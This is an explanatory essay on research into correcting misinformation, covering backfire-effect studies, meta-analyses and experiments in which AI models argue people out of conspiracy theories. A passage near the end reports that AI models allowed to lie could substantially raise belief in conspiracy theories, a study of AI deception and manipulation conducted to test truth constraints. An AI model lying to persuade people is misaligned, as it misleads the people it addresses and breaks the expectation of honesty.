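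The following spring, 197 other students read articles on several subjects, including Bush's claim that his tax cuts had increased government revenue. The correction was that revenue had fallen sharply after the first cuts in 2001 and had not recovered by 2004.

| Share agreeing with the false claim | Without correction | With correction | Number of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's weapons: conservatives | 32% | 64% | 33 |
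| Iraq's weapons: everyone else | 22% | 13% | 97 |
| Tax cuts: conservatives | 36% | 67% | 60 |
| Tax cuts: everyone else | 31% | 28% | 136 |

Nyhan and Reifler suggest that people who argue hard enough against an unwelcome fact may end up with more reasons for their view than they had before. The woman with the herbal tablets, for example, found so much new support for them that her dissonance fell below its original level.

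Nyhan and Reifler's other experiments did not show the effect. A correction of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research worked on conservatives and moderates and made no clear difference to liberals. When they repeated the Iraq experiment in spring 2006, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the claim.

The first Iraq result also depends on very few people. If half of the 33 conservatives read the correction, about five students account for the whole increase, and the margin of error is about as large as the increase. Nyhan and Reifler's main analysis, which used the full range of answers, found a clear effect, but the wording of the question could have produced it even if the students weren't being defensive.

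Suppose a student thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Iraq had weapons the troops would find, a 30 per cent chance that it had weapons but hid or destroyed them, and a 40 per cent chance that it had none. She then reads that nobody found any. This rules out the first possibility and raises the chance that Iraq hid or destroyed its weapons to 30/70, or 43 per cent. She now agrees more with the questionnaire's statement, although her belief that Iraq had weapons at all has fallen from 60 to 43 per cent. The backfire disappeared in the 2006 version, and Nyhan and Reifler mention its simpler question as one possible reason. Another is that conservatives had come to care less about the war.

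The tax result is harder to explain this way. A conservative could accept that revenue fell and still think it would have fallen further without the cuts, but this would only explain why the correction failed, not why agreement rose.

### Fifty-two issues

Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for backfire on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people and found none. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections clearly moved liberals towards the facts on 85 per cent of the issues, moderates on 96 per cent and conservatives on 83 per cent. Party still made a difference, and the researchers told Poynter (2016) that people were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other side. People responded by different amounts but in the same direction, as they did in the mixed-evidence studies where Guess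 and Coppock looked for backlash.

Nyhan himself has accepted that backfire effects are "extremely rare in practice" (Nyhan, 2021, *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*). He and Reifler also worked with the team that ran a large replication on a further study, in which correcting a claim by Donald Trump about crime made the beliefs of both Trump's supporters and his opponents more accurate.

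Poor measurement may explain some of the earlier reports of backfire. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, found that apparent backfires were more common on questions that people answer inconsistently from one occasion to the next. Answers to such questions vary whether or not people read a correction. Different studies have also reported backfires in different subgroups, as would be expected by chance if researchers divided their samples in enough ways.

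A separate worry was that corrections make a myth more familiar because they have to repeat it. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences* traces the only clear demonstration of this to an unpublished experiment with a leaflet about the flu vaccine. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* again found no backfire of this kind. It found a tentative sign that corrections might backfire among sceptical people, but this depended on the measure. After a week, the corrections no longer worked.

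A 2023 meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín, however, concluded that attempts to debunk misinformation about science were, on average, unsuccessful. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) disputes this. Chan and Albarracín had set a high standard for success, which they explain in *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026). Their measure compares the influence a correction removes with the influence the misinformation keeps. If a false report raises belief by 40 points and a correction then lowers it by 15, the remaining 25 points outweigh the 15, so the measure is negative. Chan and Albarracín call that a backfire, even though the correction has made people more accurate.

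### Accepting the fact and keeping the attitude

A person can accept a correction without changing the opinion that the false belief supported. Nyhan describes studies in which people updated their factual beliefs but then distrusted the source, or assigned blame for the facts in a way that suited their politics. He calls these "dissonance-reducing processes".

In the 2006 Iraq experiment, some conservatives who saw the correction may have stopped believing that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction but still supported the war, much as Dorothy Martin's followers stopped believing in the flood but still believed in the spacemen. The correlation between believing in the weapons and approving of the invasion was 0.54 among conservatives who saw no correction and only 0.10 among those who saw it, as we would expect if some people changed the belief but not the attitude. With about thirty people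 in each group, though, the difference could be due to chance.

People who keep an attitude after a correction aren't necessarily being defensive. Someone who had four reasons for supporting the war and lost one should support it a little less, and a short questionnaire might miss the change. It would be more suspicious if her other reasons became more important to her only after she lost that one. Researchers could check for this by asking people to rank their reasons before the correction.

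False beliefs can also survive without anyone resisting the evidence. In April 2011 President Barack Obama released his full birth certificate. The share of Americans who believed he was born in the United States rose at once but returned to its earlier level by 2012. Nyhan blames fading memories and politicians who keep repeating false claims. Many people never see a correction. In the weeks before the 2016 election, only 3 per cent of Americans who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

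### Answering a believer's own reasons

A correction may not address a reader's reasons for her belief. Suppose a woman believes that herbal tablets prevent colds because she has taken them through ten healthy winters and knows of a favourable trial from abroad. A leaflet stating that the tablets don't prevent colds addresses neither reason. Specific answers to both should persuade her if she believes in the tablets because nobody has answered these points. But if she believes in them only to avoid the discomfort of having been wrong, she is likely to find new reasons to replace the old ones.

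This is hard to test with human debaters, because few people know enough to answer whatever a believer might bring up. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) instead used GPT-4 Turbo, an AI language model. American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The model condensed each theory into one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept those who gave at least 50 and randomly assigned them either to discuss the theory with the model, which had instructions to argue against it, or to chat with the model about an unrelated topic. The conversations had three rounds and took about eight minutes.

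In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. Believers lost about a fifth of their initial confidence in both experiments. After the first, 27 per cent of those who had discussed their theory rated it below 50, compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

The change lasted through follow-ups at ten days and two months, when belief among participants in the first experiment had not clearly risen. Even if everyone who missed the follow-ups had gone back to their original view, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker examined a set of the model's claims and rated 99.2 per cent as true and none as false.

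In June 2026 *Science* warned readers about errors in the study's data. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added spurious rows to the public dataset. Their corrected record, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, reduces the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The 2024 article's exact estimates predate the correction, but the average fall in belief is still about 20 per cent. Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the main result in two independent experiments.

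The original team and its collaborators have also applied the method to other beliefs. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report that believers became less convinced and that those who initially viewed Jews unfavourably did so less afterwards. This suggests that attitudes can sometimes change when beliefs do. *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* (Uko, 2026) reports similar success with emerging conspiracy theories.

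### Facts, tone and trust

The model was well informed, but it was also polite, patient and fluent, and people may have trusted it because it was a machine. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to separate these influences by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
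|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| The model had to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The model had to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants expected a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants knew the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The statement they rated left out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| They rated their belief before setting out their evidence | 10.3 |
| The model had to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

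Only the conversations without facts were clearly less effective. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so tone or framing may have a smaller effect.

Missing facts may not explain all of the drop to 3.8. Without evidence, the model's responses relied on stories, and nine out of ten opening messages included appeals to think about those affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. Some believers may have found this irritating. In one analysis, conversations with more of these appeals produced slightly smaller changes.

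A second experiment, with 903 people, tested whether the back-and-forth mattered. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, by 11.8 after a single message answering the person's reasons, and by 1.4 in a control group that talked about something else. Most of the conversation's effect therefore came from answering the person's reasons.

People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs slightly more, but those with low trust still moved almost 11 points more than the control group. Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found comparable falls in belief when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. In an interview published by To Vima, Rand described unpublished experiments in which a neutral model was as effective as an affirming one. A condescending model was somewhat less effective, but only when people knew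 it was an AI.

A meta-analysis described in PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* found that checking a theory's dates and figures worked better than encouraging general scepticism. Offering another explanation of the events also helped.

People who respond to evidence can still be misled by it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models argue for or against theories that 3,996 Americans were unsure about. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. They were much less effective at raising it when limited to accurate information, and a later correction reversed the increase.

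### Did believers find new defences?

Believers' confidence in the theory fell just as far when the statement they rated left out their original evidence, so they were not merely admitting that one argument was bad. They also did not simply replace each refuted reason with a new one, since that should have kept their confidence steady. Their belief did not recover over the next two months, although they had time to think of better arguments. Some may have remembered their last answer and wanted to appear consistent, but this is still good evidence that many people believe conspiracy theories partly because nobody has answered their reasons.

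It does not show that they weighed the answers fairly. In the second 2026 experiment, 23 per cent of those who began above 50 ended below it, so most kept believing or were at best undecided. The average rating fell from 80.5 before a conversation to 65.9 after it. For a single person, that would mean going from odds of about 4 to 1 to just under 2 to 1, which would make sense if the model's case were only about twice as likely to exist when the theory was false as when it was true. Anyone who accepts the facts in a detailed refutation of the claim that NASA faked the moon landings should give it more weight than that. Some participants may have reasonably doubted what a machine told them, and others may have defended their theory after all.

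These results are evidence against the view that people who want to believe something will always find a way to. They fit Kunda's account better. In her account, people can believe only what they can justify, so taking away their justifications should weaken a belief even when they would prefer to keep it. The results don't refute Festinger's weaker claim, since he counted giving up a belief among the ways to reduce dissonance.

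### Who moved least

People moved somewhat less when their theory mattered more to them. In the 2024 experiments, those who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world moved by only 5.8 points more than the control group. In 2026 the effect was 9.8 points for those who considered their theory very important and 14.7 for the rest, though that difference could be due to chance. A wish to protect important beliefs would explain this pattern. Another possible explanation is that people probably have more reasons for a belief that matters to them, so three short replies would answer a smaller share of those reasons.

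In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Those who were most certain at the start changed their views most, though they also had the most room to change. In the *Just the Facts* experiments, the number of counter-arguments people had already heard made no clear difference to how much they changed their views, but those who had found earlier counter-arguments weak changed less. They may have been more stubborn or had better answers ready.

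These studies provide little evidence about reasoning skill, because the researchers did not report results for numeracy, cognitive reflection or intelligence. The closest measure is a questionnaire on open-mindedness that participants in the first 2024 experiment completed about twelve days later. Those who described themselves as more willing to revise their beliefs had changed them more, by 3.7 points for each standard deviation. This is the opposite of what the amplification claim predicts, although people may have rated themselves as more open-minded because they had recently changed their minds.

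Nyhan and Reifler found no sign that politically knowledgeable students reacted differently to corrections, but their samples were too small to rule out a difference. In the second 2026 experiment, the effect was 2.6 points smaller for each additional standard deviation of education (p = 0.056), which is the only hint that more educated people are more resistant. This could be due to chance, since the researchers examined many characteristics and education had made no consistent difference in 2024.
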